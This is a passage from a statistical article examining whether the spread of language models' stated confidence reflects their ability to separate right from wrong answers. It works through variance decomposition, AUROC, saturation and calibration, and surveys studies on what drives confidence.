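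This insensitivity to scale is why some researchers prefer the AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) chose it because models often state confidence on a distorted scale while still putting their answers in a useful order. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues point out that when a system accepts answers above a cut point, order-preserving recalibration doesn't change how many it can accept within a given error limit. So an operator could use a conversion table to double a model's SD without catching any more errors.

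### How much of the variance reflects correctness

The variance splits exactly into a part that comes from the gap between right and wrong answers and a part that does not. Write C for confidence and m for its overall mean. The mean confidence on right answers lies (1 − a) × gap above m, and the mean on wrong answers lies a × gap below it. Within each group, the average squared distance from m is the group's own variance plus the squared distance of the group's mean from m. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the answers gives

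Var(C) = a(1 − a) × gap² + a × Var(C | right) + (1 − a) × Var(C | wrong).

Only a(1 − a) × gap² reflects correctness. The rest is variation among answers that are all right, or among answers that are all wrong. In the 100-answer example the gap is 12 points, the variance is 81 among right answers and 225 among wrong ones, and the calculation is

0.16 × 144 + 0.8 × 81 + 0.2 × 225 = 23.0 + 64.8 + 45.0 = 132.8.

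So 23.0 / 132.8, or 17%, of the variance reflects correctness. This share is always r², the square of the correlation between confidence and correctness, which follows from the formula for r in the previous section.

Yates derived this split for probability forecasts and called the part unrelated to the outcome "excess" variance. He asked 38 students and academics for the chance that the home team would win each of 20 college basketball games. On average, the variance of a person's forecasts was ten to eleven times the minimum needed to produce the gap between their mean forecasts for wins and losses, so about nine tenths of it was excess. The best forecaster by Brier score had an SD of about 22 points and gave home teams that won a mean chance 28 points higher than those that lost. The worst forecaster had a larger SD, about 31 points, but gave home teams that won a mean chance 7.5 points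 lower than those that lost.

Yates advised forecasters to keep the variance of their forecasts as low as they could without losing what they knew about the outcomes. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, finds this framing confusing because a perfect forecaster has plenty of variance. In the rearranged version, a perfect Brier score requires forecasts that have the same mean and SD as the outcomes and a correlation of 1 with them. For a model with 80% accuracy, stated confidence would need an SD of 40 points. The coin-flipping model has exactly that SD, but not the required mean or correlation.

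Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, reports both the SD and the correlation for six models, so the split is easy to work out. The models had to match three handwritten exam answers to their authors, aged 17, 28 and 45, and state a confidence for each match:

| Model | SD | r | Share of variance reflecting correctness (r²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6 | −0.015 | 0.02% |
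| Grok 4.5 | 8.0 | −0.207 | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 | −0.273 | 7.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7.0 | +0.119 | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | −0.143 | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 5.2 | +0.015 | 0.02% |

The models with the widest and narrowest spread have the same negligible share. Lee picked the three texts because their writing style suggests the wrong age, so the negative correlations may not hold for ordinary questions. But the table shows that an SD of 12.6 can be almost entirely excess in a current model.

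Lee partly attributes DeepSeek V4's result to its narrow spread, and writes that confidence close to a constant cannot correlate strongly with correctness. Taken literally, this is wrong, since a model that states 91 whenever it is right and 90 whenever it is wrong has a correlation of 1. A narrow spread lowers the correlation only if noise from another source, such as rounding, doesn't shrink with the spread. Lee also notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation is still detectable, though its spread is nearly as narrow.

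The share of variance is more informative than the SD, but it can't replace the AUROC, partly because it ignores direction. A model that states 10 when right and 90 when wrong has a share of 100%.

The share of variance that reflects correctness can also be low when discrimination is excellent. Suppose a model with 80% accuracy states a confidence of 100 on half of its right answers, 60 on the other half, and 50 on every wrong one. The AUROC is 1 because every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Yet only 31% of the variance reflects correctness, because the difference between 100 and 60 counts as excess variance. Similarly, in the worked example for Stata's *brier* command, which analyses one pundit's forecasts of 20 basketball games, the AUROC is 0.88 and the share is 35%.

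AUROC can differ from 0.5 even when right and wrong answers have the same mean confidence. If a model states 90 on all its right answers, 88 on 15 of its 20 wrong ones and 96 on the other five, both means are 90 but the AUROC is 0.75.

### The limit that saturation sets

Saturation limits discrimination in a way that a small SD by itself does not. Suppose a model gives most of its answers the same top value and only a share s of them anything lower. The AUROC is highest if all the lower answers are errors. The lower answers then make up s / (1 − a) of the errors, as long as s is no larger than the error rate. Each of those errors loses to every right answer, which earns full points, and each remaining error ties with every right answer, which earns half. The AUROC therefore cannot exceed

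½ + s / (2(1 − a)).

If one of the lower-confidence answers were right instead, it would rank below every error at the top value, and one more error would have that value, so the AUROC could only fall.

With s = 3%, a model that answers 1,000 questions gives 30 of them less than the top value:

| Accuracy | Errors | Most errors the 30 lower answers can include | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
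| 70% | 300 | 30 (10%) | 0.55 |
| 80% | 200 | 30 (15%) | 0.575 |
| 90% | 100 | 30 (30%) | 0.65 |
| 95% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 0.80 |
| 97% | 30 | 30 (100%) | 1 |

The SD does not appear in the formula. If 97% of answers are at 100 and the other 3% are at 99, the SD is 0.17. If the other 3% are at 0 instead, the SD is 17, well above the 11.5 in the 100-answer example. In both cases, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.55 at 70% accuracy.

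The same reasoning applies wherever several answers share a score. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) gives the general formula for any number of groups in which every example has the same score. Within each group, every pair of a positive and a negative example contributes half a point whatever the score is, so a group lowers the highest possible AUROC only if it contains both kinds.

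The limit applies to answers with exactly the same stated confidence, but a ceiling share often covers a range of values. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, for example, counts every confidence of 95 or above as at the ceiling. By that definition, a model that stated 100 on every right answer and 95 on every wrong one would have a ceiling share of 100% and an AUROC of 1.

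That paper also objects to rankings of this kind on practical grounds, because a deployed system "cannot act on a signal identical for 97% of inputs". The seven small models it tested had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68, which it attributes to the 3–13% of answers below the ceiling. The objection is persuasive for these models, which got 59–76% of the trivia questions right. If such a model gives a lower confidence to only 3% of its answers, at least seven-eighths of its errors are still at the ceiling.

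But that argument is much weaker for accurate models, whose errors may mostly fit into that 3%. At 95% accuracy, 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. If all 30 lower-confidence answers are among them, reviewing those 30 could cut the error rate among the other 970 to 2.1%. Even if half of the 30 were right, the reviewer would catch 30% of the errors by checking 3% of the answers, ten times as many as by checking the same number at random. The AUROC in that case is only 0.64. So whether a system can act on the signal depends on how the 3% compares with the error rate, not just on how small it is.

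Saturation does limit where an operator can set the cut point for review. Suppose the operator has time to review 10% of the answers instead of 3%. The extra 70 must come from the 970 tied at the highest confidence, and if 20 of those 970 are errors, picking 70 at random will find one or two on average. Sun and colleagues found that a single stated confidence gave between 1 and 13 possible cut points, depending on the model and the questions. Recalibration cannot add more, because tied answers stay tied.

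The order in which software puts tied answers can also affect an evaluation. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) evaluated a stated confidence that took only four distinct values. Leaving tied images in the order of the data file could have let any pattern in the file affect the ranking, so the study broke ties at random and averaged over 200 draws. It also measured how much of the ranking depended on the draw, and found that neither the number of distinct values nor the share of ties predicted that dependence.

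More levels can help an operator even when discrimination hardly improves. Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced each confidence score Qwen3-32B stated with a probability-weighted average of the digits it might have written. On the SST-2 sentences, this increased the number of distinct values from eight to 630, and the share of classifications an operator had to reject to reach 98% accuracy fell from 39.7% to 28.1%. Yet the AUROC, averaged over four datasets, rose only from 0.661 to 0.670.

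## Why spread measures discrimination when confidence is calibrated

Calibration rules out both the coin-flipper and the model with reversed confidence from the previous section. If a calibrated model states 90% confidence in half of its answers and 60% in the other half, then 90% of the first half and 60% of the second half are right. The difference in confidence matches a real difference in accuracy, and the more confident half is right more often. This match is the best argument for using variance as a measure of discrimination.

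### The Brier score and its three parts

The argument starts from the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, so a lower score is better. Here and in the formulas below, confidence runs from 0 to 1. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split this score into three parts. Applied to a language model, his method groups the answers by stated confidence and works out the accuracy of each group:

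Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

- Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's confidence and its accuracy. Despite the name, a high value is bad, and zero means perfect calibration.
- Resolution is the variance of the groups' accuracies, with each group weighted by its size.
- Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy.

In the earlier 100-answer example, 87.8% of the answers given 0.9 confidence were right, as were 44.4% of those given 0.6. The Brier score is reliability (0.005) minus resolution (0.028) plus uncertainty (0.160), which comes to 0.137.

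Resolution measures discrimination, but not whether higher confidence goes with right answers or wrong ones. It is zero if accuracy is the same at every confidence level, and it reaches its maximum, a(1 − a), where a is overall accuracy, if each level contains only right answers or only wrong ones.

Yang and colleagues use this split in the appendix where they justify using variance. Under perfect calibration, each group's accuracy equals its stated confidence, so resolution, which is the variance of the accuracies, equals the variance of the confidences, Var(C).

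That step is correct, but it depends on calibration. In the 100-answer example, the variance of confidence is 0.013, less than half the resolution, because the two confidence levels are 30 points apart while their accuracies are 43 points apart. Checking calibration also requires graded answers, which are enough to calculate the resolution directly. Yang and colleagues did so in the same appendix and found that it was generally low, because most of their models gave heavily concentrated scores.

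### Formulas for calibrated confidence

Calibration also ties spread to the correlation and the AUROC. Write Y for the outcome. Mean confidence equals accuracy a, and a share c of the answers at confidence c are right, so the average of C × Y equals the average of C². The covariance of confidence and correctness is therefore the average of C² minus a², which is Var(C). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives r, and squaring it gives

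r² = Var(C) / (a(1 − a)).

The Brier score simplifies too, because reliability is zero:

Brier score = a(1 − a) − Var(C).

Yates regarded the covariance as the heart of forecasting skill. For a calibrated forecaster it is simply the variance of the forecasts.

The AUROC depends on a different measure of spread, D, the average absolute difference between two randomly drawn confidences. The derivation compares answers in pairs:

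1. Draw two answers at random, with confidences x and y, where x is at least as high as y.
2. Under calibration, the chance that the first is right and the second wrong is x(1 − y). The chance of the reverse is y(1 − x). Subtracting leaves x − y.
3. Averaged over all pairs, the share in the right order exceeds the share in the wrong order by D. Tied pairs add nothing, because x − y is zero.
4. Only pairs with one right and one wrong answer count towards the AUROC, and these make up 2a(1 − a) of all pairs. Among them, the excess is D / (2a(1 − a)).
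5. Since ties earn half a point, the AUROC is ½ plus half of this excess:

AUROC = ½ + D / (4a(1 − a)).

The calibrated model states 0.9 confidence for half of its answers and 0.6 for the other half, so its accuracy is 0.75 and the SD of its confidence is 0.15. Two random answers differ in confidence half the time, by 0.3, so D is also 0.15. The AUROC is 0.5 + 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.70. Counting pairs among 100 answers gives the same result, with 1,312.5 points from 1,875 pairs.

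For this model r² is only 0.12, so 88% of the variance is what Yates called excess. A calibrated model always has some excess variance unless it states only confidences of 0 and 1. A low r² therefore doesn't prove that the confidence contains noise, since the model may be giving accurate probabilities for uncertain answers.

In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, van Dalen (2026) simulated 100,000 patients, giving each a risk score and then generating outcomes from exactly those risks. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the AUROC was 0.83, the Brier score 0.17 and R² 33%, as the formulas predict. A bell-shaped distribution gave an AUROC of only 0.67, and one concentrated near 0 and 1 gave 0.93. The scores were perfectly calibrated in every case, so the differences came entirely from how the risks were distributed.

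### Calibrated models with the same SD can differ

Even under perfect calibration, the SD alone does not determine the AUROC, partly because the AUROC also depends on accuracy. If a calibrated model's two confidence levels are 0.95 and 0.65 instead of 0.9 and 0.6, the SD stays at 0.15 but accuracy rises to 0.80, and the AUROC becomes 0.5 + 0.15 / 0.64 = 0.73. The same spread gives a higher AUROC the further accuracy is from 50%. In van Dalen's simulations, bell-shaped scores compressed into half the range had an AUROC of 0.61 when they centred on a risk of 0.25 and 0.58 when they centred on 0.5.

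The shape of the distribution also matters, because D and the SD are different quantities. Suppose a model with 75% accuracy states a confidence of 0 on 5% of its answers, all of them wrong, and 0.79 on the rest, 79% of which are right. This model is calibrated, and its SD is 0.17, higher than the 0.15 of the model that states 0.9 and 0.6. But its AUROC is 0.60, lower than the other model's 0.70.

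Which of the two models is more useful depends on how many answers an operator can review. Checking 5% of the answers would catch 20% of the errors with the first model and about 8% with the second. Checking half of them would catch 58% with the first and 80% with the second.

In *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026), Delong and Wüthrich study this kind of disagreement for calibrated predictions in general. They compare the variance with the Gini index, which is D divided by twice the mean. *Model selection with Gini indices under auto-calibration* (2022) shows that for calibrated predictions this index ranks models the same way as the version used in machine learning, which for right and wrong answers is 2 × AUROC − 1. A model's Lorenz curve shows what share of its total confidence belongs to its least confident 10% of answers, its least confident 20%,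 and so on. If one model's curve lies below the other's throughout, the variance and the Gini index are sure to rank the two models the same way, but Delong and Wüthrich point out that this is very rare in practice. When the two measures conflict, they prefer the variance, which is based on squared error, because using the Gini index in effect means judging each model by a different standard.

The SD still limits the AUROC of a calibrated model. On a scale from 0 to 1, D is at least twice the variance and at most 1.155 times the SD. A calibrated model with 75% accuracy and an SD of 0.15 must therefore have an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.73. Without calibration, a model with the same SD could have an AUROC anywhere from well below 0.5 to 1.

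### What happens when calibration fails

Suppose the model that stated 0.9 and 0.6 now states 0.99 and 0.96 on the same answers:

| Stated confidence | Share right at each level | SD | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.165 |
| 0.99 and 0.96 | 90% and 60% | 0.015 | 0.70 | 0.234 |
| 0.95 and 0.65 | 95% and 65% | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.138 |

The SD falls to a tenth of its former value, but the AUROC stays at 0.70 because the answers' ranking by confidence has not changed. Putting the new D of 0.015 and the true accuracy of 0.75 into the calibrated formula would give an AUROC of 0.52, which would wrongly suggest that the model hardly discriminates.

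The formulas for r² and the AUROC still work if the model is overconfident by the same amount at every confidence level, because they only require a 10-point difference in confidence to correspond to a 10-point difference in accuracy. For example, if the model stated 1.0 and 0.7, it would be overconfident by 10 points at both levels, but the SD would still be 0.15 and the formula would still give 0.70, as long as a is the true accuracy and not the mean confidence.

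When confidence is not calibrated, the remedy is to recalibrate it before measuring its spread. Delong and Wüthrich replace each prediction with the average outcome at that prediction, which would turn 0.99 and 0.96 back into 0.9 and 0.6. The variance of the recalibrated confidence equals the resolution. But recalibration also requires graded answers.

### The same idea in forecasting and medicine

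Forecasters have long judged spread only together with calibration. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) proposed making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. A forecast is sharp if it is concentrated, for example on a narrow range of wind speeds, and sharpness depends on the forecasts alone. They added sharpness because calibration did not single out the best forecaster. In their simulation, a forecaster who issued the same long-run distribution every day did as well on a standard calibration check as an ideal forecaster who used the latest state of the atmosphere.

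For a yes-or-no outcome, a sharp forecast is one close to 0 or 1. A forecast of c leaves an uncertainty of c(1 − c), and the average uncertainty over many forecasts is m(1 − m) − Var(C), where m is the mean forecast. So if the mean is fixed, more spread makes the forecasts sharper. If the mean can change, forecasts can be very sharp without any spread, as when a model always states 0.99.

Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends Murphy's split from the Brier score to all proper scores, which are those that reward honest probabilities. It also shows that being better informed improves the resolution term, which is another reason to want resolution.

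Medical statisticians can predict an AUROC before they know any outcomes by assuming that the predicted risks are calibrated. Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021), in *Model-Based ROC Curve*, build on a method by van Klaveren and colleagues. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.3 counts as 30% of a patient who has the disease and 70% of one who does not. The formula above gives the resulting AUROC, with the mean predicted risk in place of *a*.

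Sadatsafavi and colleagues illustrate the method with a risk model that has an AUROC of 0.740. Halving the predictor's SD without changing its relationship with the disease lowers both the predicted and the actual AUROC to 0.641. Weakening that relationship without changing the spread of the predictions also lowers the actual AUROC to 0.641, but the predicted AUROC stays at 0.740, so the loss can be detected only from the patients' outcomes. The researchers therefore use the gap between the predicted and actual ROC curves as part of a test for miscalibration.

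### How close current models come to the assumption

The calibration of stated confidence varies widely between models. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions, asking each model every question three times. A quarter of the questions were about facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The calibration error ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

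In Murphy's split of the Brier score, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy of 0.760 gives an uncertainty term of 0.182. Its Brier score was 0.103, so resolution exceeded reliability by 0.079. The accuracies at its different confidence levels therefore had an SD of at least 28 points. That is a lot of discrimination, but the unknowable questions made it easier to achieve, because the prompt told models to state 25 if they were guessing.

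Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent commercial model, also had a wide spread but little discrimination. Nearly all of its confidences were either near 25 or between 80 and 100, yet its accuracy was almost the same at every confidence level. The study's software recorded unreadable responses as a confidence of 25, but this didn't create the cluster near 25, because all 600 of the model's responses were readable.

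Even when calibration error is fairly low, spread can be a very misleading measure of discrimination. Yang and colleagues found errors of around 0.1 for models with at least 70 billion parameters, and 0.07 on average for large models with their best prompt. Consider two models with 75% accuracy and a calibration error of exactly 0.1. The first states 0.8 and 0.7 equally often, and is right 90% of the time when it states 0.8 and 60% of the time when it states 0.7. The second states 0.85 and 0.65 equally often, and is right 75% of the time at both levels. The second model's confidence has twice the SD of the first's (0.10 against 0.05) but a lower AUROC (0.5 against 0.70).

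A mean confidence that matches accuracy is even weaker evidence. On a chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated a mean confidence of 97.9 and got 97.1% right. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated almost the same mean, 97.8, but got 84.3% right. GPT-5.6-sol's confidence may have matched its accuracy only because the quiz was easy enough to justify a high number on nearly every question.

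On hard problems, a model's stated confidence can fail to match its accuracy. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model made these forecasts before attempting the problems. Its mean forecast for the 87 valid problems was 0.617, but it solved only nine (10.3%). The AUROC was still 0.714.

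Here the error resembles a constant shift. The model solved 2 of the 42 problems with forecasts in the 0.50s and 3 of the 8 with forecasts in the 0.80s, so the two groups differed by 30 points in mean forecast and 33 points in success rate. The averages for each band of forecasts give a D of about 0.11. The calibrated formula predicts an AUROC of 0.80 using the true success rate and 0.62 using the mean forecast. Nine successes are too few to show which prediction is more accurate, but an evaluator without the outcomes could have calculated only the 0.62.

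Calibration also changes from one task to another. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small open models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with ten options per question. Stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 points above accuracy, and calibration errors ranged from 0.61 to 0.78. Confidence calculated from the models' answer probabilities was better calibrated in every case. On four easier tests, stated confidence was often calibrated about as well as those probabilities, or better. An evaluator who confirms calibration on one set of questions therefore can't assume that the SD will measure discrimination on a harder set.

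## What makes stated confidence vary besides correctness

In the earlier 100-answer example, 17% of the variance in stated confidence reflected correctness. In Lee's six models, the share was at most 7.5%. Some of the rest can be an artefact, as when the evaluation software fills in a default for a missing number, but researchers have also linked stated confidence to several properties of the models and the questions. Spread from these sources can still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones if the source is related to correctness.

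### Whether the model will stand by its answer

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind tried to separate the sources of this variance directly. In the first stage, each model answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence, either from 0 to 100 or by choosing one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Later, the model saw its answer again and had to either commit to it, which meant a fictitious user would see it, or abstain with "I don't know". The first stage did not mention abstaining.

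Kumaran then used partial η² (eta squared) to measure how strongly confidence varied with correctness and with the later decision. A factor's partial η² is the variance it explains divided by the sum of that variance and the variance the whole analysis leaves unexplained.

| Models and rating format | Combinations of model and question set | Partial η² for the later decision | Partial η² for correctness |
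|---|---|---|---|
| Four non-reasoning models, phrases | 8 | 0.11–0.48 | 0.00–0.05 |
| Four non-reasoning models, 0–100 | 7 | 0.04–0.43 | 0.00–0.06 |
| Four reasoning models, phrases | 16 | 0.25 (median) | 0.06 (median) |

The non-reasoning models were Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. The reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, were Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode. The second row leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where more than 98% of its ratings were 100. Averaged across all the tests, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.16 higher for predicting the decision than for predicting correctness.

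Spread of this kind can still help a little in telling right answers from wrong ones, because every model abstained more often on wrong answers. The difference was between 3 and 22 percentage points for the non-reasoning models. If such a model stated 90 whenever it was going to commit and 60 whenever it was going to abstain, its AUROC would be between 0.51 and 0.61. The SD of its stated confidence would be 15 if it abstained on half the questions.

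Kumaran infers that stated confidence is mainly a sign of readiness to commit to an answer. A simpler explanation is that confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains when it falls below a threshold. Confidence would then still predict whether the model abstains better than it predicts correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed from the non-reasoning models' phrase ratings whatever their answer probabilities could predict. What remained still predicted abstention in all eight combinations (median AUROC 0.64) but didn't predict correctness (median 0.49).

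The test assumes that answer probabilities capture most of the information available to the model. That is less plausible for reasoning models, whose stated confidence had a higher AUROC for correctness than answer probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. The result could also mean that the models estimate correctness but get it wrong, since a model with a false belief would both state high confidence in it and commit to it. Kumaran's claim is comparative, and stated confidence does carry some information about correctness. The experiments do not identify what in the models' training produced the pattern.

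*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, an earlier study by Kumaran and four colleagues, offers similar evidence. Stated confidence helped predict when four models would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for answer probabilities, although it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than those probabilities did.

### How hard the question is

The previous section included a calibrated model that stated 95 for half of its answers and 65 for the other half. Suppose that it gives 95 to every easy question and 65 to every hard one:

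| Questions | Right | Wrong | SD | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy, confidence 95 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100 hard, confidence 65 | 65 | 35 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All 200 | 160 | 40 | 15 | 0.73 |

The confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only by separating easy questions from hard ones. This helps an operator who receives both kinds, because a person can review the hard half and catch 35 of the 40 errors, but it doesn't help an operator whose users ask only hard questions. The pooled AUROC also depends on the mix of questions, and would be 0.68 if 90% of them were easy.

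Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a more extreme case, with ten answers to each of 100,000 questions. Difficulty was spread evenly from 0 to 1, and confidence was the chance of a right answer at that difficulty. The AUROC was 0.83, the same as for van Dalen's evenly spread patient risks, even though confidence could not separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

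In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) looked for this pattern in 20 real models. They used six test sets covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming, with 421 to 1,000 questions from each. Before attempting each question, the model had to say yes or no when asked whether it could solve it.

The models' yes/no answers about which questions they could answer largely agreed. The researchers used general-knowledge questions from SQuAD, a reading test, with the reading passages removed. A single shared scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in the confidence the researchers inferred from the yes/no answers. The models differed mainly in where on that scale their answers switched from yes to no.

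This shared scale only partly matched actual difficulty. On SQuAD, its correlation with a similar scale based on the models' performance was 0.59. The correlation dropped to 0.23 when the researchers kept only questions on which between 10% and 90% of the models succeeded and between 10% and 90% answered yes. On the mathematics set Omni-MATH, the same restriction lowered the correlation from 0.43 to 0.08. Some of this drop is automatic, because leaving out the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range of both scales, which usually lowers a correlation.

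Confidence was also a poor guide to which of two models would do better. When one model answered yes and another no, the model that answered yes was barely more likely to be the one that succeeded. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, and it disappeared among models of similar accuracy. It persisted on the MATH set of competition problems, at 0.072, but only between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Moran and Whiting found that the reasoning models often solved the problem before replying that they could.

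They also asked individual models the same confidence question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as a graded confidence. In six of seven comparisons, the share of all the models that had answered yes predicted the individual model's correctness better than its own graded confidence did. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.622 with its own confidence and 0.750 with the share across all models.

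Moran and Whiting conclude that a model's judgements of its abilities roughly reflect what language models can do in general, but little about what that particular model can do. Their evidence is strongest for quick judgements made before answering. Confidence stated after answering can also draw on the attempt, which in *Beyond Calibration* greatly improved how well Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones on mathematics.

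Models also differ in their average stated confidence. In Lee's tests, mean confidence ranged from 62.4 to 88.3 across models and conditions, a large difference compared with the spread within any one model. Lee found that the stated number predicted which model had produced it much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. So if an operator pools the logs of several models, part of the spread will only reflect which model answered. That part helps separate right answers from wrong ones only if the models that state higher numbers are also more accurate.

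### How long the model reasons

Stated confidence can also vary with the length of a model's written working. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* included one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On 409 trivia questions, the model tended to state lower confidence when its working was longer (rank correlation −0.41). The correlation was still −0.36 after adjusting for question difficulty.

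One possible explanation is that reasoning interferes with the confidence the model then states, which other researchers have called the reasoning contamination effect. Another is that hard questions take more words and deserve lower confidence. Adjusting for difficulty weakens the second explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a general difficulty score can miss questions that are hard for this particular model.

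Under either explanation, this spread could help discrimination. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), the length of the working alone separated right answers from wrong ones on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 for eight models. The researchers had predicted a stronger link for reasoning models, but their average AUROC was no higher than that of the other models (0.872 against 0.878). A model that steadily lowered its confidence as its working grew would therefore discriminate well on MATH-500. It might do worse on uniformly hard questions, where earlier work found length to be a weaker signal.

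The phrases a model uses in its working may also affect its confidence. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, looked for phrases associated with high or low confidence in seven models. They mostly took confidence from answer probabilities instead of asking the models for a number. Some phrases that sound doubtful, such as "maybe" and "options hmm", were associated with higher confidence. When the researchers told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence, Phi-4 mini's AUROC rose from 0.509 to 0.711, with almost no change in accuracy.

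Ozaki and colleagues take such changes as evidence that the phrases affect confidence. But when they told the models to use the same phrases, calibration error also fell in five of the seven. The effect may therefore come partly from adding an instruction, whatever its content.

### Wording and repetition

Small changes to the instructions seem to add little spread. Xia and colleagues gave eleven models the same questions with ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". When the meaning of the answer stayed the same, the SD of stated confidence across the versions averaged about one point out of 100 on science questions (SciQ) and two on another factual set (PopQA). These figures are hard to judge without the models' overall spread, since a model that always states 95 would have an SD of zero.

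The same study found that stated confidence depended little on the answer. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7. The gap in confidence between two answers with different meanings was only about 3 points larger on SciQ, and 7 points larger on PopQA, than the gap between two answers with the same meaning. Usually at most one of two conflicting answers can be right, so confidence that barely changes from one to the other is little help in choosing between them. Confidence based only on the difficulty of the question would show much the same pattern.

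A model's stated confidence can change with the wording of an answer, even when the meaning stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave answers to five open models and had them write only the probability that each answer was correct. Confidence in a correct trivia answer depended on which accepted form of it the models were given. Correctness can't explain that difference, because all the accepted forms are right. The models' confidence also barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and they gave higher confidence to their own wrong answers.

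*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a related bias, in which models were more confident in an answer when they gave it than when the user did. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the user gave the answer but as high as 60% when the model did. In an ordinary test, every answer is the model's own. If the bias raises confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones, it narrows the gap in confidence between them and makes discrimination worse.

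Repeating a whole test shows how much of the spread in confidence is stable. Cacioli's original run of Zhipu's GLM-5 model stopped after 598 questions, and Cacioli ran it again three months later with the same prompt and settings. The model's two answers were both right or both wrong on 98.5% of those 598 questions, but the confidence numbers from the two runs had a correlation of only 0.71. If both runs had the same variance and independent noise, about 71% of that variance came from stable differences between questions and the other 29% from something that changed between the runs.

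It isn't clear what changed between the two runs. Cacioli used temperature 0 both times, which should make the results nearly identical, so the provider may have altered the model or the way it runs. The AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.759, but the first run had only 35 errors and the second 38, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

A spread that stays the same across runs isn't necessarily useful. If a model always gave more confidence to answers written in a certain way, it would produce the same numbers in every run, but the part of the spread due to writing style would be unrelated to correctness. A high correlation between runs shows only that the spread isn't random noise.

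### Mechanisms inside the network

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for the components that produce high confidence in wrong answers. The models answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced each wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one and selected the cases where this sharply lowered the model's confidence. They traced the drop to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Cutting 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74–79% of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones in these cases.

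Confidence fell even when a correct answer replaced a wrong one. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues tried other replacements with Qwen on PopQA: a different wording of the correct answer, a plausible wrong answer, and an unrelated phrase of similar length. All of them reduced the preference for high numbers by similar amounts. They infer that these components respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

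However, these cases were selected because confidence fell, so the finding may not describe stated confidence in general. Replacing other wrong answers with the correct ones raised the model's confidence, and the ten most important components in those cases were entirely different.

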